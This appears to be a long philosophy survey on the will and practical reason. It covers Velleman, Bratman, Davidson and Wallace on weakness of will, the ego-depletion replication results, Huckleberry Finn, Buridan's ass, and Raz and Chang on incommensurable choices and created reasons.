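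Velleman asks which mental state could play the agent's part of considering her motives and adding her weight to one of them. It can't be a motive that she might examine and reject, because whatever did the examining would then be playing her part. So it must be a motive behind the examining itself, and Velleman proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When the nurse sees that she has better reasons to take the post than to refuse it, this desire adds its force to her motives for taking it. If she asks whether she should let this desire move her, she is looking for a reason, so it is already moving her.

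Both sides can accept part of this. A desire moves the nurse, as Hume would expect, but it is a desire to do what her reasoning supports. That desire doesn't determine what counts as a reason, so it leaves open whether her final ends come from judgement or from love. Korsgaard gives reason a larger role, arguing that people constitute themselves as agents by acting on its principles.

*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for the agent inside her own mind. It argues that the standard causal account creates the problem, and that we should look at the agent's place in the world instead. If that is right, we don't have to identify the nurse with any part of her mind.

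Another objection is that people sometimes knowingly do what they have less reason to do. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* disputes the idea that practical reasoning must aim at a justification, and notes that the best-known arguments against it appeal to such cases. If the nurse sees that she should stay on the train but gets off, another motive has outweighed her desire to follow reasons. Velleman's account then seems to imply that something in her acted without her, though she may insist that she got off the train herself.

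In a passage that Velleman quotes, Frankfurt raises a different objection, that Kant's purely rational will "has no individuality whatsoever" and its commands come from no one in particular. The desire to follow reasons is just as impersonal, since every agent has it. Velleman can accept this because he denies that "the self" names any single thing. What directs a person's actions, what she thinks of as distinctive of her, and what connects her to her past may be three different things. The objection is damaging only if all three must be the same.

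### Policies about what to count as a reason

In work from 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Michael Bratman argued that intentions play a role in long-term planning that beliefs and desires together can't. For example, once a nurse intends to start a new job in September, she stops comparing jobs and looks for a flat. A *policy* is an intention that covers a series of occasions, such as never working two night shifts in a row.

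Bratman later applied this to the problem of which motives speak for a person. Some policies are about what to count as a reason. Suppose the nurse draws up the ward's rota and notices that she would enjoy giving the worst shifts to a colleague who once insulted her. She may have a policy of giving that kind of satisfaction no weight. She still wants revenge, but her policy excludes that desire from her deliberation. If she has a policy of giving weight to her patients' comfort, and that policy doesn't conflict with her others, her concern for their comfort speaks for her.

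This gives Bratman an answer to Watson's question about why any one attitude should have special authority. Policies have it because they organise a person's thinking over time, not because they are of a higher order. When the nurse makes a decision in December, she takes account of what she settled in June. Many philosophers, following Locke, think this sort of continuity is part of what makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Velleman calls Bratman's approach a promising alternative to Frankfurt's.

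A policy belongs to the will because the nurse adopts it and sticks to it, and her judgement need not dictate it. She may think that her patients' comfort and her own rest are both valuable, have no view about exactly how much weight each deserves, and still have a policy that fixes the weights. But the policy is also part of her reasoning, because it determines what she treats as a reason. Bratman can therefore hold that the will takes account of reasons without holding that the intellect supplies all of them.

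But people can also be estranged from their policies. A man may follow strict rules about food out of an anxiety he wishes he could lose. Bratman can say that such a man isn't satisfied with his policy, but then much depends on what satisfaction is, which is close to the question Watson asked about decisive commitment. Bratman's account also fits planned lives better than spontaneous ones. Someone who dives into a river to save a stranger may be wholly behind what she does without a policy that covers it.

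### When a person's deepest commitments change

Suppose that ten years after taking the post, the nurse no longer cares about nursing or her mother, and lives entirely for a political movement. Frankfurt's view suggests that in one sense she has not survived. Velleman quotes Frankfurt's discussion of Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commanded, and loved both. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon had to betray himself whichever he chose, and that "there is a sense in which the person he had been no longer exists". Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who thinks of himself in a similar way. The nobleman signs a document that gives his land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so he thinks that if he loses them, she will no longer be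 dealing with the man to whom she made the promise.

Velleman objects that Agamemnon plainly survives in the legend, because his wife later murders him for what he did. He thinks Frankfurt confuses a person's *sense* of who she is, which can fall apart when her commitments do, with her being the same person. Velleman suspects that people like to believe their loves are part of their essence because they are afraid of losing them. This guess about motives doesn't show that the belief is false, but the Agamemnon example does seem to count against a literal reading of Frankfurt. On a weaker reading, Frankfurt means only that the nurse has lost what gave her life its particular character. His 2004 lectures allow that love comes and goes within a single life, which fits the weaker reading better.

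For Watson, much depends on how the nurse changed. If she gave up her old commitments one at a time, judging each by the values she still held, she had a standpoint throughout and the change was her own doing. If she lost all her values at once, she had no standpoint from which to reject them. Watson says that someone who disowns all her normative judgements at once loses her identity as an agent. Even so, the nurse might soon have new values and be an agent again, with the same memories and debts.

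Such a change is much less threatening on Velleman's own account. The nurse wanted to act in accordance with reasons when she chose the hospital, and she still wants to now that she hands out leaflets. He thinks she is connected to her earlier self because she can remember the ward from the inside, as the person who worked there, and not because she has kept any of her motives. A complete change of heart could therefore leave both her agency and her identity intact.

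On Bratman's account, survival is partly a matter of degree. If the nurse revised her policies gradually and in light of earlier ones, her life has the continuity that gives policies their authority. If she dropped them all overnight, she broke one of the connections between the earlier and later parts of her life, though she may keep her memories and many ordinary intentions. Velleman agrees that plans and policies help connect a person to her past and future, but denies that a plan has a privileged role just because it matters greatly to her. On Velleman's view, the nurse's promise to repay the loan on her first flat connects her to the woman who signed for it as surely as her old devotion to nursing would have.

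## When people act against their own judgement, what has failed?

On Watson's account, people act freely to the extent that their judgements about what is worth doing determine what they do. Yet people also seem to act freely against those judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts Bratman's example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early and will need a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway.

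When someone intentionally acts against his own judgement of what is best, philosophers call it *akrasia*. If Sam's case is what it seems to be, his judgement did not determine his choice, and a voluntarist can argue from his case instead of from the rebel angels. An intellectualist has to show that something was wrong with Sam's judgement.

### Did Sam really think it best to stop?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that no one who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. Most people would say that Sam drank another glass because pleasure overcame him. Socrates replies that if pleasure is the only good, this means Sam chose the smaller good because good overcame him, which makes no sense. He concludes that Sam must have measured wrongly. Nearby things look bigger than distant ones, and in the same way Sam overestimates the pleasure of the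 next glass relative to the pain of tomorrow's headache.

This fits a man who thinks the wine is worth it and changes his mind the next morning, but Sam says at the time that it isn't. The argument also depends on there being only one kind of good. If wine gives Sam something that a clear head can't, he can want the wine while judging that a clear head matters more. Plato himself later described Leontius, who stares at the bodies of executed men although he recognises that it is shameful. *Freedom and Temptation* compares the conflict Plato describes between reason, spirit and appetite to a civil war in the soul.

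Aristotle tried to keep part of Socrates' view. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes having knowledge from using it, since a geometer still knows his theorems when he is asleep. Strong passion puts people in a similar condition. What they say is then poor evidence of what they are thinking, because a drunk man can recite verses by Empedocles without understanding them. Sam may know that he ought to stop but not be using that knowledge when he reaches for the bottle. Aquinas's angel, who knew God's rule but failed to consider it, went wrong in much the same way.

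Sam really is a little drunk, so Aristotle's comparison may suit him better than most people. But he understands his friend's question and weighs his reasons correctly, rather than just reciting words, and we can easily imagine the same conversation before his first glass. Aristotle also describes people who deliberate and then don't stick to their conclusion, and unused knowledge doesn't seem to explain all of them.

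The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached Socrates's conclusion with a different argument. He held that judging "I ought to stop" commits Sam to the command "let me stop", and that nobody sincerely accepts a command to himself without obeying it when he can. If Sam pours the glass, then either he couldn't help it, or by "ought" he meant only that other people would say he should stop. Both happen, but they don't cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when only one was his. He did it without snatching or losing control of himself, and remarked that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

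### Davidson's three principles

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Davidson said he was certain that akrasia occurs. He thought people deny it because they accept two attractive principles that seem to rule it out. Applied to Sam, his three principles are:

1. If Sam wants to stop more than he wants to drink, and believes he is free to do either, then he will stop if he does either intentionally.
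2. If Sam judges that it would be better to stop than to drink, then he wants to stop more than he wants to drink.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their better judgement.

The first two seem to imply that Sam won't intentionally drink if he judges it better to stop, which contradicts the third. Davidson's solution depends on distinguishing two judgements. Sam first judges that it is better to stop in light of his early start, and better to drink in light of how good the wine tastes. Each judgement is relative to a particular consideration, and neither commits him to a conclusion. He then judges that, in light of everything he considers relevant, it is better to stop. Davidson calls this an all-things-considered judgement and holds that it is still relative to those considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Sam to a detective who notes that all the evidence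 points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

The unconditional judgement is simply that it is better to stop. Davidson's second principle is about this judgement, but an akratic person acts against the all-things-considered one, so the three principles are consistent. Sam doesn't contradict himself, but he violates what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. He has a reason to drink, but he himself doesn't think it is good enough.

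Bratman devised Sam's case as a counterexample to this solution. Sam says without qualification that it would be best to stop, so Davidson has to claim that Sam hasn't quite drawn that conclusion. The only evidence for this claim is that Sam is drinking, which is evidence only if one already accepts the first two principles. Unlike a detective who holds back in case new evidence turns up, Sam isn't waiting for anything. Some people probably do see which action their reasons favour and never make up their minds, as Davidson describes, but Sam doesn't seem to be one of them.

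Anyone who takes Sam at his word has to give up one of the first two principles. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, rejects the second, arguing that how strongly a person wants something may not match how much he values it. For example, he may want a reward more strongly than he thinks it deserves because it is close at hand. Mele thus keeps Socrates's point about nearness without supposing that Sam has mismeasured anything. Critics reply that if an excessively strong want simply causes Sam to drink, he looks like Frankfurt's unwilling addict and is not acting freely.

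### Wallace's separate power of choice

R. Jay Wallace gives up the first principle. In *Three Conceptions of Rational Agency* (1999), he compares three accounts of how people's views about their reasons guide what they do.

Wallace uses *internalism* to mean the view that all motivation comes from particular desires that a person simply finds in himself. On this view, if Sam had put the cork back, his judgement would have worked only by triggering a desire he already had, perhaps to do well at work the next day. Wallace thinks this isn't really guidance, because it leaves Sam dependent on happening to have the right desire.

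*Meta-internalism* adds a higher-order disposition that comes with being a rational agent, such as the desire to act in accordance with reasons that Velleman posits. When Sam judges that he has most reason to stop, this desire combines with his judgement to give him a new motive for stopping.

*Volitionalism*, which Wallace defends, says that people also have motivational states they control directly, namely their decisions and intentions. His argument for it from akrasia runs roughly as follows:

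1. When Sam pours the glass, he is still able to do what he judges best. He could have stopped, even with the desires he had at that moment.
2. If the strongest desire always determined what a person did, Sam could not have stopped with those desires.
3. So something besides the strength of his desires settled what he did.
4. His judgement didn't settle it, because it favoured stopping.
5. Sam therefore has a power of choice distinct from both desire and judgement.

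Wallace thinks meta-internalism fails this test because it only adds another desire to those already competing. If Sam's desire to follow reasons was too weak that night, neither that desire nor anything else in him could have governed his action.

The first premise is very close to what Scotus believed about the will. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wallace's collected essays, Wallace's view seems to require that people can choose otherwise with the same desires, although he denies that moral responsibility requires that kind of freedom. A Humean can interpret the premise more modestly. Perhaps "Sam could have stopped" means that he would have stopped if his friend had stayed, or if he had pictured the next morning more vividly. That would distinguish Sam from a man who would have drunk whatever happened, while still allowing that Sam's strongest desire moved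 him.

Altehenger (2021) defends desire in more detail in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*. She borrows a theory on which people have two motivational systems, one deliberative and one impulsive, and only desires in the deliberative system can start an act of self-control. Sam, for example, could distract himself or think of the wine as tomorrow's headache. His craving belongs to the impulsive system, so it can't oppose the start of such an act, and his wish for a clear head can prompt one even though it is weaker than the craving. This explains how people can resist their strongest current desire. But if Sam doesn't try to distract himself, Altehenger has to say that his deliberative desires were too weak to make him try, and Wallace will ask again whether he could have tried.

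Wallace also has a problem, because he has to explain why Sam poured the glass if neither desire nor judgement settled his choice. He answers that a desire makes the worse option look attractive, which makes the choice partly intelligible afterwards. That explains why Sam took drinking seriously as an option, but not why he chose it, which Scotus also left unexplained.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, also argues for volitionalism by comparing choice with belief. It is paradoxical to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to stop, but I'm going to have another", and people say things like the second fairly often. Believing something commits a person to its truth, so he can't consciously judge something true and believe the opposite, whereas choosing something doesn't commit him to its being good. Scotus drew almost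 the same contrast between intellect and will.

### Clever pursuit of a rejected end

Suppose Sam's bottle runs out at midnight. He thinks he should be in bed, but he remembers the one shop in town that is still open, checks that he has cash and takes the back road because the main one is closed. He reasons very well about the means to an end he rejects. Wallace calls this ability to reason about means *cleverness*, and uses a similar example about a late-night search for rum.

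This makes it harder to explain akrasia as the result of a clouded mind. Aristotle could reply that Sam is using one piece of knowledge and not another, but Sam's thinking is now much more orderly than that of a man mumbling poetry.

The example is also a problem for Korsgaard, who thinks that choosing an end includes endorsing it as something one has reason to pursue. In her view, the requirement to take the means to one's ends comes from this endorsement. Sam doesn't endorse his end, yet if he set out to buy wine and left his wallet at home on purpose, he would be irrational in a further way. So the requirement seems to apply to him without the endorsement.

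But if the requirement applies, we might conclude that Sam has a reason to drive to the shop, which seems wrong. Wallace avoids this conclusion by applying the requirement to combinations of attitudes. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday, and that the shop closes early on Tuesdays, has to accept that the shop will close early or give up one of those beliefs. If he has misread the calendar, he should give up the belief that it is Tuesday. Likewise, Sam must either drive to the shop or give up his plan to buy wine, and by his own judgement he should give up the plan.

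A person can therefore be good at finding means to an end that he judges he shouldn't pursue. This counts against the idea that people must judge whatever they intelligently pursue to be worth pursuing. It doesn't by itself support volitionalism over Hume, who would say that Sam's end came from a desire and that he used reason to find the shop.

### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have been wrong to identify akrasia with weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a man who is convinced by the arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway. If the man cheerfully admits he never intended to give it up, he is akratic, but we wouldn't normally call him weak-willed. We would if he had repeatedly vowed to give it up and kept giving in.

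For Holton, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a *resolution*, which is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires he expects to have later. Suppose Sam resolves on Sunday to have no more than two drinks on a weeknight, because he knows a third will seem like a good idea after the second. If he has a third on Tuesday, he is weak-willed even if he has talked himself into thinking it would be best. In that case he isn't akratic, because he is doing what he now judges best. According to a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks ordinary temptation usually works like this, while addicts often break their resolutions and act against their current judgement as well.

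The word "unreasonable" makes an exception for foolish resolutions. A man who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, isn't weak for drinking on the second day. But Holton's claim about ordinary usage was too simple. He and Joshua May tested how people use the phrase "weakness of will" and concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012) that several factors affect its use and that neither Holton's earlier definition nor Mele's was quite right. The distinction is still useful, whatever people call the two failures, because failing to choose what one judges best is different from failing to carry out what one has chosen.

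Holton then asks how anyone manages to keep a resolution. A theory that appeals only to beliefs and desires has difficulty explaining this, because each time Sam considers a third glass, he can think that one more will do little harm and that he can cut down from tomorrow. A Humean can reply that Sam also wants to be someone who keeps his resolutions, or that he believes he will never cut down if he gives in tonight. Either might outweigh his desire for the wine.

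Holton objects to the view that people keep a resolution just because one desire is stronger than another, since keeping a resolution feels like an effort. When experimenters ask people to hold back their emotions or thoughts, their pulse and blood pressure rise. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty, which along with the strength of people's desires and intentions helps determine what they do. The measurements are good evidence of effort but not of a separate faculty, because holding two strong desires in check might also be stressful.

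In his 2009 book, Holton treats a resolution as an intention paired with a second-order intention that protects it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second-order intention as easily as the original one. If willpower protects the second-order intention, it could presumably have protected the original directly.

In *Receptivity and the Will*, Hinchman (2009) tries to explain both failures without Wallace's power of choice or Holton's willpower. He compares acting on one's judgement to following a partner in a ballroom dance. The follower's steps are her own actions, although her partner decides where they go, and following can take a lot of effort if she is angry with him. Sam follows his judgement in the same way, and to do so he has to trust it. If he mistrusts it, he ought to reconsider the matter. Hinchman says that the akratic person mistrusts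 his judgement but doesn't reconsider.

This explains effort well, and it also explains someone who half suspects that his diet was a silly idea. But Sam gives no sign of doubting that he should stop. Hinchman could say that Sam's drinking shows mistrust, but "mistrust" would then just mean not doing what he judged best.

### Experiments on whether willpower runs out

Holton also cited psychological evidence that willpower tires like a muscle. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the idea in 1998 under the name *ego depletion*. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes a typical experiment. Some participants start with a task that takes self-control, such as naming the colour of the ink in which a word is printed when the word names a different colour. Others do an easy version, in which word and ink match. Everyone then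 does a second task that takes self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

The early results looked strong. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average difference between the two groups of about three-fifths of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.62), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. But small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Hagger and Chatzisarantis acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016) that a reanalysis correcting for bias among small studies put the effect close to zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that one method of correction reversed the effect's direction.

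Two large projects then tested the effect with methods that the researchers had registered in advance:

| Year | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |

Neither result was distinguishable from zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis led the first project, although their earlier work had supported the theory. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, led the second. Her team calculated that their data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the modest effect they had specified beforehand. When they included the participants their rules had excluded, they found a tiny but statistically significant effect of 0.08.

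Defenders of depletion argue that the tasks weren't demanding enough. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in Baumeister's original version first got used to crossing out every letter *e*, then had to break the habit by following complicated rules. The replication used complicated rules but never established the habit. This is a fair criticism of the replication, but it doesn't explain why Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, also found no effect with a different and widely used task, in which participants have to control their attention while watching a video.

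Another suggestion, from a 2010 study with 60 participants, was that only people who believe willpower is limited run out of it. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, considered the study's statistical evidence shaky enough to justify a preregistered repeat. Vohs and her colleagues had already looked for this pattern in their much larger sample without finding it.

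So Holton can no longer rely on the claim that resisting one temptation noticeably weakens people against the next, at least over the few minutes these experiments last. But a faculty can exist without tiring quickly, just as eyesight doesn't fail after ten minutes of reading. A post on the Brains Blog, *the will*, argues that the capacity to form and keep intentions varies between people, and that stress and drink can affect it. Both claims could be true even if this capacity doesn't draw on a limited supply of anything.

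Even strong depletion effects wouldn't have proved that willpower is a separate faculty, since tired participants may have wanted to stop trying. The experiments have even less bearing on Wallace's view, because nobody in them judged one action best and then chose another. The power of choice he describes could also exist whether or not it weakens with use.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has absorbed his society's morality, so he thinks that helping Jim is robbing Miss Watson, who claims to own Jim. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck says he is white, and afterwards despises himself for being too weak to do right.

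By the usual definition, Huck is as akratic as Sam. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett introduced him into the modern discussion in 1974 as someone whose sympathy defeats his bad moral principles. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck is moved by more than squeamishness. On their journey, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, with his own hopes and fears, and this makes him unwilling to betray Jim. Those facts about Jim also make it right to protect him. Huck therefore responds to good reasons, although he doesn't recognise them as reasons and would deny that he had any.

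Arpaly argued in 2000 that acting against one's judgement can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. Whenever Emily reconsiders, she discounts how restless, sad and unsuited to the work she is. If she left on impulse, she would act against her judgement but in line with most of what she believes and wants. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgement "is just another belief", with no special authority.

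Defenders of the traditional view answer that Huck and Emily still reason badly, because anyone who ignores her own conclusion about what she has reason to do has made a mistake, however well things turn out. They may be right, but this mistake is small compared with the one that led Huck to his conclusion, and he could have removed the conflict between his judgement and his action just as well by handing Jim over.

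Huck's case is a particular problem for Watson's early account. In a cool and honest moment, Huck would say that a decent boy returns other people's property. On Watson's account, his values therefore favour turning Jim in, so his lie is unfree and only betraying Jim would have been fully his own act. Few readers of the novel would agree. An intellectualist can give a better account by allowing that the intellect includes more than the conclusions a person would state. Huck sees that Jim is a friend who trusts him, which is a kind of understanding, and he acts on it.

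That reply could rescue intellectualism too easily. If Huck's lie reveals a judgement he would deny having made, someone could say that pouring the glass reveals Sam's hidden judgement that drinking is best, and no action would count as akratic. The intellectualist needs evidence of the hidden judgement other than the action it is meant to explain. There is some evidence in Huck's case, because he has come to treat Jim as a friend, and later in the book he tears up a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, although he believes he will go to hell for it. We have no similar evidence about Sam, who pours himself another glass and says it's a mistake.

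## What decides when reasons do not settle the choice?

Sam judges one course best and takes another. Philosophers have also imagined agents whose judgement favours neither course. In one example, a hungry ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay. If it can move only towards the bale it has more reason to choose, it will stay where it is and starve. The example is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, although it does not appear in his surviving writings.

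The theologian al-Ghazali had discussed a human version in the 1090s, in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*. A man wants two dates that are exactly alike, but can take only one. Al-Ghazali thought it obvious that the man would take one, and concluded that the will is a power to pick out one thing from another just like it. He was answering philosophers who argued that God could not have chosen a moment to begin the world, because every other moment would have been just as good.

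An intellectualist can agree that the man takes a date. The man judges that eating either is better than eating neither, and which one he takes may depend on something he doesn't notice, such as which hand he uses more. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz thought that something always tips the balance, but Bridges (2023) reports in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’* that Leibniz allowed that perhaps only God and the angels could know what. Even if al-Ghazali is right, the power he describes would settle very little about a person's values, because the two dates are alike in everything the man cares about. It would settle much more when the options differ in ways that matter.

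### When neither job is better

Suppose the nurse finishes comparing her two jobs and concludes that neither is better overall.

It doesn't follow that the two jobs are equally good. Philosophers test for equality by slightly improving one option, which makes it the better one if the two were equal. If the jobs were equally good, another £200 a year would make the city post better than staying. The nurse would prefer the improved offer to the original one, but she may still be unable to say that it is better than staying. In that case, the jobs were not equally good.

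The test can't rule out ignorance. One job may be better without her knowing which, and £200 wouldn't tell her. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, sets this possibility aside and asks what follows if there really is no determinate answer. He calls two options incommensurate (the more common word is *incommensurable*) when neither is determinately better and they are not determinately equal. Philosophers explain such cases in three main ways:

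- Joseph Raz, who wrote on law and practical reason, held that the options are *incomparable*, so no comparison between them is true.
- Ruth Chang, who also works on practical reason, holds that some of them are *on a par*. They can be compared, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.
- John Broome and Elson hold that it is *vague* which option is better, as it can be vague whether a man is tall.

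In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang illustrates parity with the sharp thrill of a bungee jump and the languid pleasure of a hot bath. Ranking them on one scale would require an exact exchange rate between the two kinds of pleasure, and another between kind and amount. She finds it implausible that such rates exist, but still thinks the two pleasures can be in the same neighbourhood of value.

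Chang argues that we can't rule out a fourth relation by definition, although many people find it obvious that better, worse and equal are the only possibilities. She imagines a community that recognises only better and worse. A member who was told that his talk was exactly as interesting as another wouldn't know whether to feel flattered. We would say that the community had overlooked a relation, and we may have overlooked one too. The example doesn't show that a fourth relation exists, but a defender of parity can add that the nurse easily ranks her present job above a dreadful city post. If that post improved a little at a time, it would be odd for one small improvement to make the two jobs incomparable.

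### Raz's two conceptions of agency

Raz thought that choices like the nurse's are normal, and he argued that if they are, philosophers have misunderstood how reasons lead to action. On what he called the *rationalist conception*, a person typically acts as she does because she sees stronger reasons for it than for anything else she could do. On the *classical conception*, which Raz defended, her reasons rule out some options and leave several eligible, and she chooses among those. Chang (2013), in *Raz on Reasons, Reason, and Rationality*, quotes his remark that reasons mainly serve to make certain responses "eligible, appropriate".

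Two equally good dates don't threaten the rationalist conception because, as Elson points out, the reasons for each are still as strong as any. But if the nurse's two jobs are incomparable, neither is even as good as the other, so there is no best-supported job for her to choose.

Rationalists reply that her choice would then be unintelligible, even to her. She could say only that she saw no more reason to go than to stay, and went. Her going would seem like something that happened to her. Raz accepted part of this reply and used it to argue for the classical conception. Bridges reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

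1. When someone acts intentionally, a complete explanation of her action includes the reasons she saw for it.
2. A complete explanation says why she did this rather than any of the alternatives.
3. Her reasons can explain this only if she saw stronger reasons for this action than for any alternative.
4. In typical cases she did not.
5. Therefore, in typical cases, a complete explanation includes something besides her reasons.

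Raz assigned this further part of the explanation to the will, which he defined as the ability to choose and to perform intentional actions. The medieval voluntarists thought the will could go against reason's judgment, but Raz gave it a role only where reason doesn't settle the choice. He said little about how it works. His main suggestion was that people have wants in a "thick" sense, meaning attachments that reason permits but doesn't require. In the terms used here, such attachments are desires, so what Raz calls the will may be largely Hume's passions, within limits that reason sets.

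The fourth premise is also less secure than the nurse's case suggests. Elson points out that Raz must deny that desires provide reasons. If wanting city life more than village life were itself a reason for the nurse to go, her desires could settle many choices that other considerations left open. Someone who accepts Hume's or Williams's view of reasons will therefore expect fewer unsettled choices than Raz did.

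### Does an explanation have to rule out the alternatives?

Bridges accepts that reasons often support several options equally well, but he rejects the second premise. In his view, no explanation is complete in an absolute sense. For example, a woman says she drove into town to get a haircut. If someone asks why she didn't take the train, she can cite the reduced timetable, then the mayor's budget, then the city politics that put him in office. All of this bears on why she drove, and how much of it she needs to mention depends on what the questioner wanted to know.

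Perhaps Raz meant only that an explanation in terms of a person's *reasons* is incomplete unless it rules out the alternatives. Bridges argues this is false, because reasons for action differ from reasons for belief. Evidence that a train leaves at nine is also evidence against its leaving at ten, since both can't be true. A reason for an action concerns an end the action would serve, and other actions may serve that end just as well.

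Bridges gives the example of a cake he baked to thank a neighbour. He saw that a cake would express his thanks, and that baking it wouldn't interfere with anything else he cared about, as it might have if he had promised his wife not to use up the flour. He knew a bottle of wine would have been just as suitable. Bridges thinks his reason fully explains why he baked the cake, and that he made no mistake by not asking whether it was the best possible present. Even if he had looked for the best present, two might have tied.

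If Bridges is right, Raz's argument doesn't establish that a separate power settles the choices reason leaves open. The man's hunger explains why he took the date he did, and perhaps nothing explains why he didn't take the other. This also gives voluntarists a partial answer to the objection that they can't explain free choices, but only for choices the agent's reasons support. It doesn't help Scotus explain why the nurse would refuse a post she judges best.

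Bridges's argument is most convincing for presents, because the cake and the wine serve the same end. The nurse has two ends, and each job damages one of them. Bridges allows that in harder cases people can't just check that an action leaves their other ends alone, and need some other way to judge it good on the whole. He could still say that the nurse went for the training, but that doesn't explain why training mattered more to her than being near her mother. If nothing explains that, then what she cared about doesn't explain why a large part of her life went as it did.

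### Chang on creating reasons

Chang finds that result deeply unsatisfying. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) calls the usual view of rationality *passivist*. On this view, a rational agent recognises her reasons and responds to them appropriately, but plays no direct part in determining what they are. On Chang's *activist* view, a rational agent also creates some of her reasons.

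Chang asks us to imagine a student reading philosophy on a sofa. What matters in his situation could be finishing his homework, other people's suffering, or having fun. Chang assumes that values such as autonomy, well-being and meaning in life make each of these situations acceptable. A passivist can then say only that he has sufficient reason to be in any of them and just ends up in one. Chang imagines a machine that, at every moment, randomly puts each person on the planet in one of the situations they have sufficient reason to be in. Nobody would be acting irrationally, but she thinks people would have no direct control over how they led their lives. Raz could answer that, in his account, a person's own attachments determine which situation they are in, so the selection isn't random.

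To explain how anyone could create a reason, Chang first asks what makes a fact a reason. Suppose that a woman's being good with numbers is a reason for her to become an accountant. Chang calls whatever makes it so the reason's *source*, and distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Facts about value.** Her talent is a reason because accountancy is a good career for someone who has it. Plato and Parfit held views of this kind.
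- **Desires.** Her talent is a reason because she wants to spend her days working with numbers. Hume, Williams and Street hold views of this kind.
- **Willing.** Her talent is a reason because she wills it to be one.

People don't directly control what is valuable or what they desire. Adapting an example of Anscombe's, Chang points out that someone offered a million dollars to want a saucer of mud for its own sake couldn't simply start wanting it. She therefore calls reasons that come from value or desire *given*. People do directly control what they will, so they create the reasons that come from willing. Chang accepts both given and created reasons, and thinks that one fact can be a reason in both ways. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, gives the example of someone whose doctor says he is ten pounds overweight. That fact may be a reason to give up sugar because giving it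 up would be good for him, because he wants to be healthy, or because he has committed himself to treating the fact as a reason.

The nurse wills that a particular fact, such as the training on offer, be a reason for her to go. This is different from deciding to accept a job. Chang compares this act of will to giving an invented word a meaning. If someone stipulates that "corisplay" means the sound of leaves rustling in the wind, the word has that meaning for her. If she later uses it differently, she breaks only her own rule, whereas the nurse would be failing to respond to a genuine reason if she ignored one she had created.

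Chang explains this difference by saying that the nurse puts her very self behind the reason, which Chang calls *commitment*. The training already counted in favour of the city post, but it counts for more after she commits, so she now has most reason to go. A colleague in the same position could commit to being near her family, and would then have most reason to stay.

The idea of putting oneself behind a reason is suggestive, but it doesn't explain how a commitment gives a fact more weight. Elson contrasts this kind of commitment with a promise. If he promises someone £10, the promise is a new fact that gives him a reason to pay. Chang's kind of willing is supposed to change how much the existing facts count, and Elson finds this much harder to accept.

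### Why Kantians and existentialists do not hold this view

Kant and Korsgaard also trace reasons to the will, but Chang denies that anyone can create reasons, in her sense, on their views. On her reading, the categorical imperative governs a Kantian agent's willing, so it isn't up to the agent which reasons that willing provides. Those reasons come from the imperative itself or from the value of humanity. Chang admits that this reading is controversial and notes that Korsgaard allows people's practical identities to guide some of their reasons.

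Existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre think people are free to choose in any way. On the standard interpretation, which Chang follows, this is because they think there are no reasons. On this view, people may talk afterwards as if reasons had supported their choice, but nothing they say binds them. Chang thinks that a created reason does bind the person who created it, and that this person can go wrong by neglecting it.

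### Could someone create a reason for murder?

Elson reports that Chang, in a 2009 paper, held that created reasons can justify an action only if given reasons have not already ruled it out. Chang was replying to the objection that, if willing creates reasons, a man might justify killing his uncle by willing that the uncle's money be a reason to do so. Elson compares given reasons to the fence around a playground. People's commitments can settle what they do inside the fence, but murder is outside it.

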